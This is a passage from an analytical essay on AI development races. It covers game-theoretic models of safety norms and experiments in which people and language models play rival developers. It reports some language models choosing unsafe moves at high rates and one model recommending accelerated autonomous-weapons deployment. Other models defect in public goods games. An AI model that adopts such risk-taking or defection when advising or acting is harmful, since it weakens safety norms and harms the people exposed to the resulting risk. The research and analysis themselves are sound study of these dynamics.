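| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 30 | −60 | −60 |

If only unsafe developers bear the damage, a developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does, so unsafe work cannot spread from a minority. If both bear it, a developer with a safe rival still does better by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, however, it loses 60 by being unsafe and 90 by being safe, because the damage comes either way and unsafe work offers a chance of the prize. Unsafe work would then spread once it reached about 73 percent of the industry, so shared damage can deter the first developer from abandoning safety norms but cannot restore them once unsafe work is normal.

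Even the deterrence of the first refuser depends on how companies make decisions. If a disaster hurts every developer equally, including those in other races, the difference between their earnings doesn't change, so companies that copy whoever earns most would still copy the unsafe one. A company that thinks ahead would notice that its own shortcuts raise the risk to itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people imitate in this way. It fitted a model of such imitation to human play, and the model reproduced the drop in unsafe choices at the highest risk level. Boards of directors probably calculate more than that, at least about dangers they believe in.

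### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

For companies and governments that do weigh the consequences of racing, much of the argument is about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced, so an agreement to hold back needs enforcement. In a coordination game, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, so an agreement needs mutual confidence more than penalties. This version is often called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other.

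When the prize is near and *s* is 1.5, the race model is a prisoner's dilemma if the probability of disaster is between 33 and 67 percent, and a coordination game if the probability is higher.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result with a simpler model. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each can proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. If either accelerates, both suffer harm.

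Suppose, for illustration, that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Its expected payoffs are:

| Situation | Shared harm of 10 | Shared harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| It keeps to the baseline, rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
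| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

A country that accelerates alone gains 20 before subtracting the shared harm, because its chance of first place rises by 25 percentage points and first place is worth 80 more than second. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is below 20 and a coordination game if it is above 20. But if the rival accelerates, the country does better by 20 in both columns if it accelerates too, however large the harm is.

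Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. As in the late regime, caution is easier to sustain when AGI is further away. With a shared harm of 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, two countries that each choose one pace for the whole race can both stay at the baseline if doing so earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 10 more. But careful work may not earn more in the meantime. In the model of Han and colleagues it earns less, so a longer wait for AGI helps there only through disaster risk, retaliation and detection.

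*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that people who take the danger seriously are already in a stag hunt. It compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, with a pause in which nobody builds it. A developer that builds alone wins if it keeps control of the AI and causes a catastrophe for everyone if it does not. Building alone is worth doing only if the chance of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from catastrophe. The threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

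The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent, because a rival could build the system in secret and win outright. The essay argues that this fear explains why a country would race against a rival that is already racing, but not why it would start a race. The chance of doom needed for deterrence does not depend on how bad losing would be.

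One commenter objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, particularly for a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save their own life. The objection is serious because the low thresholds depend entirely on the ratio between the value of winning and the harm of catastrophe. The essay points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, but those estimates don't measure how much either of them values winning.

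The essay's 10 percent differs from the 67 percent at which a lone unsafe developer fails in the race model mostly because each model assumes a different size of disaster. In the race model, an unsafe developer that causes a disaster loses only its winnings. If the disaster also does damage worth *d* times the prize, the 67 percent falls to 67/(1 + *d*), which is 33 percent for damage equal to the prize and about 7 percent for damage nine times as large. For the same two levels of damage, the essay's formula gives 50 percent and 10 percent.

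In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues, in reply to the RAND report, that a large shared harm will not stop a race already under way. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, that it has an even chance of being safe, and that a failure costs each side 100. The side that deploys first receives half the prize on average, minus 50 for the expected catastrophe and 10 for the investment. The other side gets no prize and also loses 50. Since both sides lose the 50, going first is better than letting the other side go first whenever the prize exceeds 20. But going first is better than no deployment only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because both sides would rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by doing so. A larger catastrophe makes the region wider.

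This is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because Tan assumes the rival will deploy, and in that case accelerating is also the best choice in the RAND model, whatever the harm. The dispute is about whether developers can still believe that their rivals will wait. Tan's calculation is a good guide once someone has refused to hold back, but a poor one before then, when holding back may prevent the catastrophe altogether.

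Tan also shows how concern about safety can itself drive the race. If a developer believes that its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, then going first is worth an extra 100 to it. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to hurry. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as having justified their companies' pace this way. Such a developer would refuse to slow down because it thinks the world is safer if it goes first, and its rivals may well think the same about themselves.

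Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to go first. In the example with equal safety, if the second side received 40 percent of the prize, the prize would have to exceed 100, rather than 20, for going first to be worthwhile. If the second side received half, neither side would gain by going first.

The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same danger, and Abraham and colleagues list unequal costs and benefits among its omissions. For a minority of refusers, this may be the most important omission. Suppose that in the RAND example one country expects no harm from accelerating and the other expects a harm of 30. The first expects 80 from accelerating alone and 60 from holding back, so it accelerates. The second would have held back if the first had, but now it expects 10 from holding back and 30 from accelerating. One developer that does not believe in the danger can therefore make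 a developer that does believe in it race as well, provided that the disbeliever has a real chance of finishing first.

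## Experiments in which people and language models play AI developers

The race models assume that developers weigh the risk of disaster and react to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people into such a race. They preregistered their main hypotheses (recorded them before collecting data), and the data supported none of them. Raising the maximum risk of disaster from 60 to 90 percent did not make people play more safely, and people's general taste for risk did not predict how they played. The findings about rivals, which matter most for unravelling, come from exploratory analyses that followed these null results, so they still need confirmation.

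### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. The steps and payoffs per round came from the race model, so an unsafe move moved a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one and always earned more in that round. Races lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each.

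Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the company's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had made six unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything it had earned.

Races were expected to last nine rounds. Players who never changed course would earn, on average:

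| Own strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so there is no real dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, safe and unsafe play form a coordination game.

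From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results. In a simple comparison, its players were significantly less safe than the others. But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the players at 60 percent risk and 43 percent at 90 percent. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

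The players' indifference to the rise in maximum setback risk from 60 to 90 percent is less reckless than it sounds, because someone who was unsafe in 56 percent of rounds faced a risk of about 50 percent under the 90 percent maximum, and only if they won or tied. Still, if a risk of that size restrains people so little, fear of their own disaster is unlikely to be enough to sustain a safety norm.

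### What the players reacted to

The strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. In the fullest regression, a rival's unsafe move has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just been safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either move, a rival's unsafe move is associated with a rise in the chance of an unsafe move from 50 to 65 percent.

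The preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, has a smaller coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), equivalent to a rise from 50 to 57 percent. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from pairs that were less safe than others throughout. Members of such a pair would tend to make unsafe moves in neighboring rounds even if neither reacted to the other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although it gave the paper its title. When both players had just been safe, the coefficient for each step a player was behind was 0.296 (p = 0.048), which would raise an even chance of an unsafe move to 57 percent. If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient falls to 0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe, the estimates instead show slightly more unsafe play the further ahead they were. The effect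 of position is hard to isolate because unsafe moves are faster, so people inclined to make them tend to end up in front.

Players who opened with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later. The regression coefficient is 0.291 without controls for what happened during the race. With those controls, it falls to 0.217 and is only marginally significant.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, because each move depends on both players' earlier moves. The results fit the conditional cooperation seen in the token game, but they can't show how much more safely a player would have played against a safer rival.

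### Four strategies

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Three come from the race model: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. The fourth, which they call conditionally antisocial safe, copies the rival's previous move, as conditionally safe does, but starts with an unsafe one. Two players who use this fourth strategy keep copying each other's unsafe opening and are unsafe in every round, while two conditionally safe players never make an unsafe move. Copying can therefore sustain a norm or destroy it, depending on how the race begins.

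A company that always plays safe is easy to exploit in this race. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds, a rival that makes one unsafe move and then stays safe wins by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The rival earns about 99 on average, while the safe company earns 8.6.

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, conditionally safe players do best, partly because losing the race can then be better than winning it. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind, so it misses the prize but avoids the setback. It earns 16.6 over nine rounds, compared with an average of 6.8 if it had been unsafe from the start. Real companies could not rely on falling behind to avoid a setback, because a careless company can have an accident without leading the race.

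*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that if players nearly always copy whoever earns more, the model predicts unsafe play rates of 99 percent at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent, and 2 percent at 90 percent. People's rates were far less extreme. To fit their behavior, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation so weak that a player copies someone who earns 50 units more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also had the model's players switch to a random strategy 5 percent of the time. With that much noise, the model will produce moderate rates of unsafe play at every risk level, so the fit is weak evidence that people follow these strategies.

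### Language models in the same race

Both researchers also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), which ran seven language models through the same race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The right-hand column shows which feature of the race best predicted a player's next move.

| Player | Unsafe moves, first five rounds | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
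| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's previous move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's previous move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's previous move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

Some of these averages combine very different rates of unsafe behavior at different risk levels. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was high. This policy is close to the one that would earn two identical players the most. Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite were unsafe in every round at the lowest risk, but at 90 percent they were unsafe in 54 and 70 percent of rounds, respectively. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 12 to 15 percent of rounds whatever the risk.

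People varied far more than the language models did. A clustering program grouped 760 human and model players by their first five rounds and found 11 common patterns, leaving some players unassigned. All 11 patterns occurred among the people. Every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two patterns, both of which begin with two safe moves, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's players fell into three mostly safe ones. An industry run by copies of one model could therefore be much more uniformly safe, or uniformly unsafe, than one run by people.

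The models' policies were also easy to change. In a separate test, the researchers added a description of the company's executive to the instructions, on a six-level scale from cautious to risk-seeking. Changing the executive from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's play, by contrast, had almost no relation to the taste for risk they had shown beforehand.

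It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers put 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of the questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. The larger models may do much better, but a sensible-looking series of moves doesn't prove that they do.

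### Advising restraint or acceleration

Governments and companies might also ask a language model whether to hold back. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to recommend actions in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, with the same model advising both sides separately. In one scenario, a defense minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating deployment.

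These answers were typical of the two models. In the 490 scenarios built as prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. The average was 47 percent, and it rose only to 57 percent in the stag hunts. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 18 percent in the prisoner's dilemmas to 85 percent in the stag hunts, as one would expect of an adviser that looks after its own side but trusts the other. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 98 to 70 percent.

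The models' choices also depended heavily on how the games were presented. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish action 91 percent of the time on average. In contrast, describing a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised the share of choices that were best for both sides together from 62 to 93 percent, across six models and all types of game.

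The benchmark is less informative about unravelling, because each scenario involves one decision and neither side can react to the other. It does suggest that cooperative models do worse when a different model advises the other side. In those pairings, results were 6 points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Scores for particular models also go out of date quickly. The providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests.

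### More than two companies

In a race between two companies, one company that refuses to follow safety norms is already half the industry, so there can be no minority. Retaliation is also simple, because there are no other careful companies that an unsafe response could hurt.

*Humans Are More Diverse* extended the race to three, four and five companies, but only for two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself. The share of unsafe moves was:

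| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share sales of 4 per round and safe work costs each of them 1, so two safe companies earn 1 each per round, three earn 0.33, four earn nothing and five lose 0.2. A rise in unsafe play could reflect these lower earnings from safe work rather than the presence of more rivals.

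The results therefore can't show whether larger industries race harder. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, predicts that they do, using a mathematical model in which the labs share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's total hazard, at any given level of effort shared by all labs, is the same however many labs there are. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

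The closest thing to a test of a minority's effect comes from a public goods game rather than a race. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put language models in groups of five where members could talk but no one could punish. In groups of its own copies without communication, Alibaba's Qwen Plus never contributed, and xAI's Grok 3 contributed in only 16 percent of decisions. When one Qwen joined four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cooperation stayed at 99.5 percent over 20 rounds. In mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell toward zero by the end.

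In experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, which model defected and who the other group members were seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of defectors. Given these results, their conclusion that a group can restrain one defector but not two is too simple. They tested every group of five different models out of six, with and without an elected manager who could punish. Without the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, even the one without Grok, but by only half a point in the group without Qwen. They also count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a group could have cut its contributions from 20 tokens to 1 without lowering the reported cooperation rate.

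### From players to companies

The human players were competing for £2, which is a reason to doubt that companies would behave the same way. Evidence on whether the size of the stakes matters is mixed. *Economic Games on the Internet* reports that playing for $1 instead of nothing did not significantly change contributions in a public goods game. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reviews earlier experiments and finds that stakes of up to a few weeks' earnings generally have little effect. For example, contestants on the television show *Friend or Foe* cooperated about as often for $16,000 as for $200 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

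However, *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when the stakes were larger, both in absolute terms and relative to what they might have expected. According to the review, cooperation fell over the lower half of the range of stakes and then levelled off.

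If that carried over to AI, companies with billions at stake would be less careful than the players in the experiment. But the game show contestants faced no risk of disaster. Larger stakes in an AI race raise both the value of winning and the damage from a setback, and we can't tell from the game shows which would influence companies more.

The results of the group-decision experiments described earlier are also mixed, and none of those groups answered to investors or to a regulator that could stop a launch. A board might forbid a shortcut that a single executive would take, or demand one that the executive would rather avoid.

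Role-playing exercises come closer to real organizations. In *Intelligence Rising*, a training workshop from the Cambridge research center CSER, participants play elected officials and their advisers, and chief executives and their executive teams. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games over four years and describes races as destabilizing and international cooperation as crucial. Its evidence is the facilitators' observations, with no comparison group that played under different conditions. This evidence can suggest how a race might go wrong, but not how much a single developer contributes by refusing to follow safety norms.

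The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of companies' reactions than for their size. We can reasonably expect some companies to respond to an unsafe rival by taking shortcuts too, since people did so in both the token game and the race. But the 56 percent rate of unsafe play is almost no help in estimating how often companies would do this. The race also did not include the harm that real accidents do to outsiders, because a setback affected only the player who suffered it.

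### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which several people race and the experimenters control one player and make it act unsafely. Such an experiment would address the weakness in the exploratory findings, because the experimenters would randomly choose which groups had an unsafe member. Apart from chance, any difference in how the other players behaved would then be an effect of that member.

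An experiment could use groups of five companies, four of them run by people. In some groups the fifth company would always make safe moves, and in others it would always make unsafe ones. Other groups could have three people and two unsafe companies, to test whether the second unsafe company does more damage than the first. With 172 groups, the number of pairs in the human study, the first comparison would need 688 participants. Paying them at the same rates as in that study would cost less than £5,000 before recruitment fees.

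To compare groups of different sizes, the experimenters would also have to adjust the payoffs. If they set total sales at 2 per company, each company would earn 1 per round if all were safe and 2 if all were unsafe, whatever the group's size. The prize is harder to adjust, because a fixed prize of 100 gives five tied companies only 20 each, while a prize that grows with the group makes winning alone more tempting.

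Varying the unsafe company's speed would help to separate the two causes of unravelling. If it moved 1.5 steps at a time, people might copy it because they were afraid of losing. If it took risks but moved only half a step at a time, it would pose no competitive threat, so anyone who copied it would be following its example or acting out of resentment. The public goods experiments give some reason to expect that reaction, but no race experiment has tested for it.

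Players who match the average behavior of their rivals should react less to one refuser when there are more companies, as in the token game, but players who react to whichever company is in front could respond just as strongly regardless of the number of companies.

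## How many developers there are and how many refuse

Experiments and models give different answers on whether larger groups find it harder to cooperate. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports on the token game played in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students, where the large groups contributed at least as much as the small ones. *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1988) models players who cooperate as long as others do, and concludes that this kind of strategy is likely to evolve only in quite small groups. Both results can be right, because a single refuser does little harm in the token game but a great deal in Boyd and Richerson's model.

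### What a contributor needs from the others

In experiments by Isaac and colleagues, students had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and most had several days to decide on each round. Most earned course credit instead of cash. Each token they contributed returned either 0.30 or 0.75 to every member, regardless of group size. At 0.75, group size had no discernible effect on contributions. At 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of 4 and 10, and three groups of 40 that played for cash contributed even more. In the groups of 100, well over a third of the students missed the deadline in each of the later rounds. The software recorded their contributions as zero, so some of the apparent free riding was probably forgetfulness.

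Isaac and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how much help a contributor needs to break even. At a return of 0.30, a student who contributes one token loses 0.70, and recovers it if the others contribute 2.33 tokens between them. That is 0.78 tokens from each of the others in a group of four, but only 0.02 from each in a group of 100. Four full contributors do better than they would if nobody contributed, whatever the size of the group, so contributors in a group of 100 still gain when 96 members refuse, while those in a group of four lose if even one does.

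This works only if the return stays the same as the group grows. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions fell over the ten rounds, much as they had in small groups at 0.30. At that return, a group of 40 needs 34 full contributors to break even, so at most six can refuse. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups do worse when the return shrinks with size, and that group size alone did not explain the difference.

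As the AI industry grows, only some benefits of restraint lose value. A published safety technique is as useful to each of forty developers as to each of four. The commercial value of public trust is probably closer to a fixed sum, which more developers must share as they compete for the same customers. New entrants should therefore weaken a developer's motive to protect the industry's reputation more than its motive to share research.

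The results of later experiments are less consistent. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reviews several, including one with 1,110 participants that again found higher contributions in larger groups. In another, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return was low and less when it was high.

### Waiting for everyone else

In Boyd and Richerson's model, players meet in random groups and play repeatedly. A reciprocator cooperates if enough of the others cooperated last time. If one player in ten always refuses, a reciprocator that requires all the others to cooperate has a 73 percent chance of getting three cooperative companions in a group of four. The chance of getting nine in a group of ten is 39 percent, and the chance of getting 99 in a group of 100 is about 1 in 34,000. A more tolerant reciprocator keeps cooperating when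 the group includes refusers, but then the refusers earn more than it does, and their strategy spreads. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, put the limit on group size at around ten members, unless they are close relatives.

The students playing the token game could respond to a refuser by contributing slightly less, and in a group of 100 one refuser barely changed the total. They also played for only ten rounds and brought their motives from outside the laboratory. In the evolutionary model, cooperation disappears unless cooperators keep earning more than refusers.

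Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested the effect of group size while holding the main payoffs fixed. In the basic version of their game, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6, whether the group had two members or nine. Players could change their choice at any moment, and games lasted a minute on average. Across all versions with a simple choice between cooperating and defecting, cooperation fell from 57 percent of the time in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Groups of four or more rarely had everyone cooperating at once.

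Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about the other players. Suppose that everyone either defects throughout or cooperates until somebody defects. Cooperating in the first round costs 4 points. If all the others cooperate too, it gains 4 points in every later round. With nine later rounds expected, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that *all* the others cooperate is above one in nine. The confidence this requires in each of them rises quickly:

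| Players in the group | How likely each of the others must be to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 9 | 76% |
| 20 | 89% |

Nobody in this example has refused yet, but the possibility that someone will is enough to stop a cautious player from starting. A refusal becomes more likely with every additional player. AI developers that would stop testing as soon as any rival did are in the same position.

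A milder response might help, such as cutting safety work a little when one rival refuses. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* found that graded reciprocity could establish itself from a much wider range of starting points than all-or-nothing reciprocity. But it could realistically spread through a population of refusers only if contributors lost almost nothing on balance by contributing. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's players, however, cooperated much less when they could choose any level between none and full. This fits the self-serving matching in the Zurich experiments, since a graded choice lets people contribute slightly less than the others.

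Developers could also deal with each other one at a time. *The role of reciprocity* (2012), a blog post, objects that Boyd and Richerson's model leaves out how reciprocity usually works in large groups, through many overlapping relationships between two people. The experiment in *Think global, act local* supports this objection. Participants contributed to a large common pot and could also withhold cooperation from neighbors who had contributed less than they had. Contributions held steady regardless of group size, but fell in groups without this option. AI developers also deal with each other in pairs, for example when they exchange safety research, but a refuser that wants nothing from the others would lose nothing if they withheld cooperation.

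### Falling to the lowest effort

Large groups do worst when the least careful member sets the result for everyone. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

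A student who expects the others to choose 7 should also choose 7. In the first round, about a third of the students chose 7 and hardly any chose 1. Yet in all seven groups of 14 to 16 students, the lowest effort fell to 1 within ten rounds. When fixed pairs played the same game, most reached 7.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the previous game. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. In a pair, the partner must be 50 percent likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be 95 percent likely to. A few nervous or careless members can therefore lead a large group to choose 1 without wanting to.

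*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) found a partial way to keep large groups from falling to low effort. Groups that started with 12 members fell to low effort as usual. Other groups started as pairs and added members slowly, and the newcomers saw how the group had played so far. Some of these groups were still coordinating on high effort when they reached 12 members. Seeing the earlier play seems to have been essential, because it gave newcomers a reason to expect high effort from the others.

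For weakest-link safety norms, this favors starting with a few developers that already trust one another and admitting others gradually. This approach would not help against a developer that refuses on principle, unlike Weber's newcomers, who wanted to match the group and only needed to know what it was doing.

### Norms that need only enough followers

Many norms fall between these cases and work as long as enough developers follow them. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models AI researchers deciding whether to follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. The researchers work in groups, and those who follow the guidelines give up part of their resources. If too few in a group comply, every member risks losing some or all of what they have. Successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of 100.

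Cooperation was more successful in small groups, when it required little sacrifice, and when people believed that failure was likely and serious. A researcher's choice changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one complying member short. If a group needs half its members to comply, and half the population complies, the chance of this happening is 50 percent in a pair, 25 percent in a group of ten and 18 percent in a group of twenty. If failure would reduce a member's payoff by 40 on average, it is worth giving up as much as 20 to comply in the pair but only about 7 in the group of twenty.

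Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, had earlier reached the same conclusions about small groups and high risk with a similar model. But they found that strict requirements for success help cooperation, whereas LaCroix and Mohseni found cooperation more likely when fewer members need to comply. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* agrees with Santos and Pacheco, noting that shrinking a group until it needs every member can make cooperation possible.

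In a group of five, for example, suppose each member loses 50 on average if the group fails and 10 by complying. Complying is then worthwhile for a member when the chance that their choice decides the outcome is above 20 percent.

| Followers needed | Cooperation spreads once this share complies | It then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 24% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 100% |

The strict rule is harder to get going but holds better afterwards, because nobody can skip the cost without bringing on the loss.

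Putting a permanent refuser in every group reverses the comparison. Groups that need all five members always fail, so the others have no reason to comply. Where three are enough, the remaining four comply 92 percent of the time, up from 76, because each is now more likely to be needed. Their groups reach the target 97 percent of the time, up from 91. A norm that doesn't need everyone to comply can therefore survive a refuser. This holds only for developers that weigh how likely they are to be needed. Resentful ones might behave more like the conditional cooperators in the token game.

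LaCroix and Mohseni recommend aiming guidelines at small, independent groups, such as single laboratories, rather than seeking worldwide agreement all at once. In their model, however, the loss from failure stays within the group that failed. If any group's failure would harm everybody, dividing an industry of twenty developers into four groups of five does not reduce the danger. If each group had a 91 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only 68 percent of the time. Small groups are better suited to norms with local benefits, such as protecting an institution's reputation.

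People's choices in this model also depend on the risk they perceive, not the actual risk. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences may do less harm than understating them. Overstating them could backfire, however, with developers who already suspect that warnings about AI serve their rivals' interests.

### Which developer refuses

The models so far treat all developers alike. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) runs the race model on networks in which most developers compete with only a few others and a handful, called hubs, compete with many. Each developer races against all its competitors and sometimes copies one with higher total earnings.

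Unsafe work was less common on these networks than in a population where everyone competes with everyone, for almost all the speeds and risks that Cimpeanu and colleagues tried. Restricting who competes with whom was not enough to reduce it, since the results hardly changed when they placed the developers on a grid with four neighbors each.

They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most connections. When the prize was distant, converting only the largest hub, one developer out of 1,000, made the whole population safe in most runs. When the prize was near, safety increased as they converted more hubs, then levelled off when they began converting less connected developers.

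Cimpeanu and colleagues did not test permanently unsafe developers, but the race model's payoffs suggest what a hub that refuses would do. Take a near prize, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60 percent chance of disaster. A hub with 20 rivals earns, on average:

| Hub | All rivals safe | All rivals unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1,200 | 600 |

An unsafe hub among safe rivals earns the most, so its rivals begin to copy it, which halves its earnings. A safe hub earns more as its rivals copy it, and eventually earns more than an unsafe hub whose rivals have copied it. A company that competes with both hubs would then tend to copy the safe one. A hub that refuses to act safely is therefore dangerous mainly when no safe company is equally prominent.

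A small company that refuses and has two safe rivals earns only 120. Other small companies might copy it, but a hub earning 1,000 has no reason to. In an industry structured this way, one refusal by a leading company would do far more damage than several by small ones.

Hubs have an advantage because the model adds up each developer's earnings across races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by the number of its rivals, the networks behaved almost like the uniform population. Frontier AI may be closer to this version, since the leading companies all compete with one another. Prominence could still matter for other reasons, for instance because smaller companies take a leader's practices as the industry standard.

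### Overturning a convention

The best-known figure for how large a minority must be to change a group's convention is 25 percent, from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola and colleagues, 2018). In an online experiment, people in groups of 20 to 30 met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money when the names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added people who always proposed a different one. These newcomers made up 15 to 35 percent of the group across trials. Minorities of about 25 percent or more won over most of the group, and smaller ones failed.

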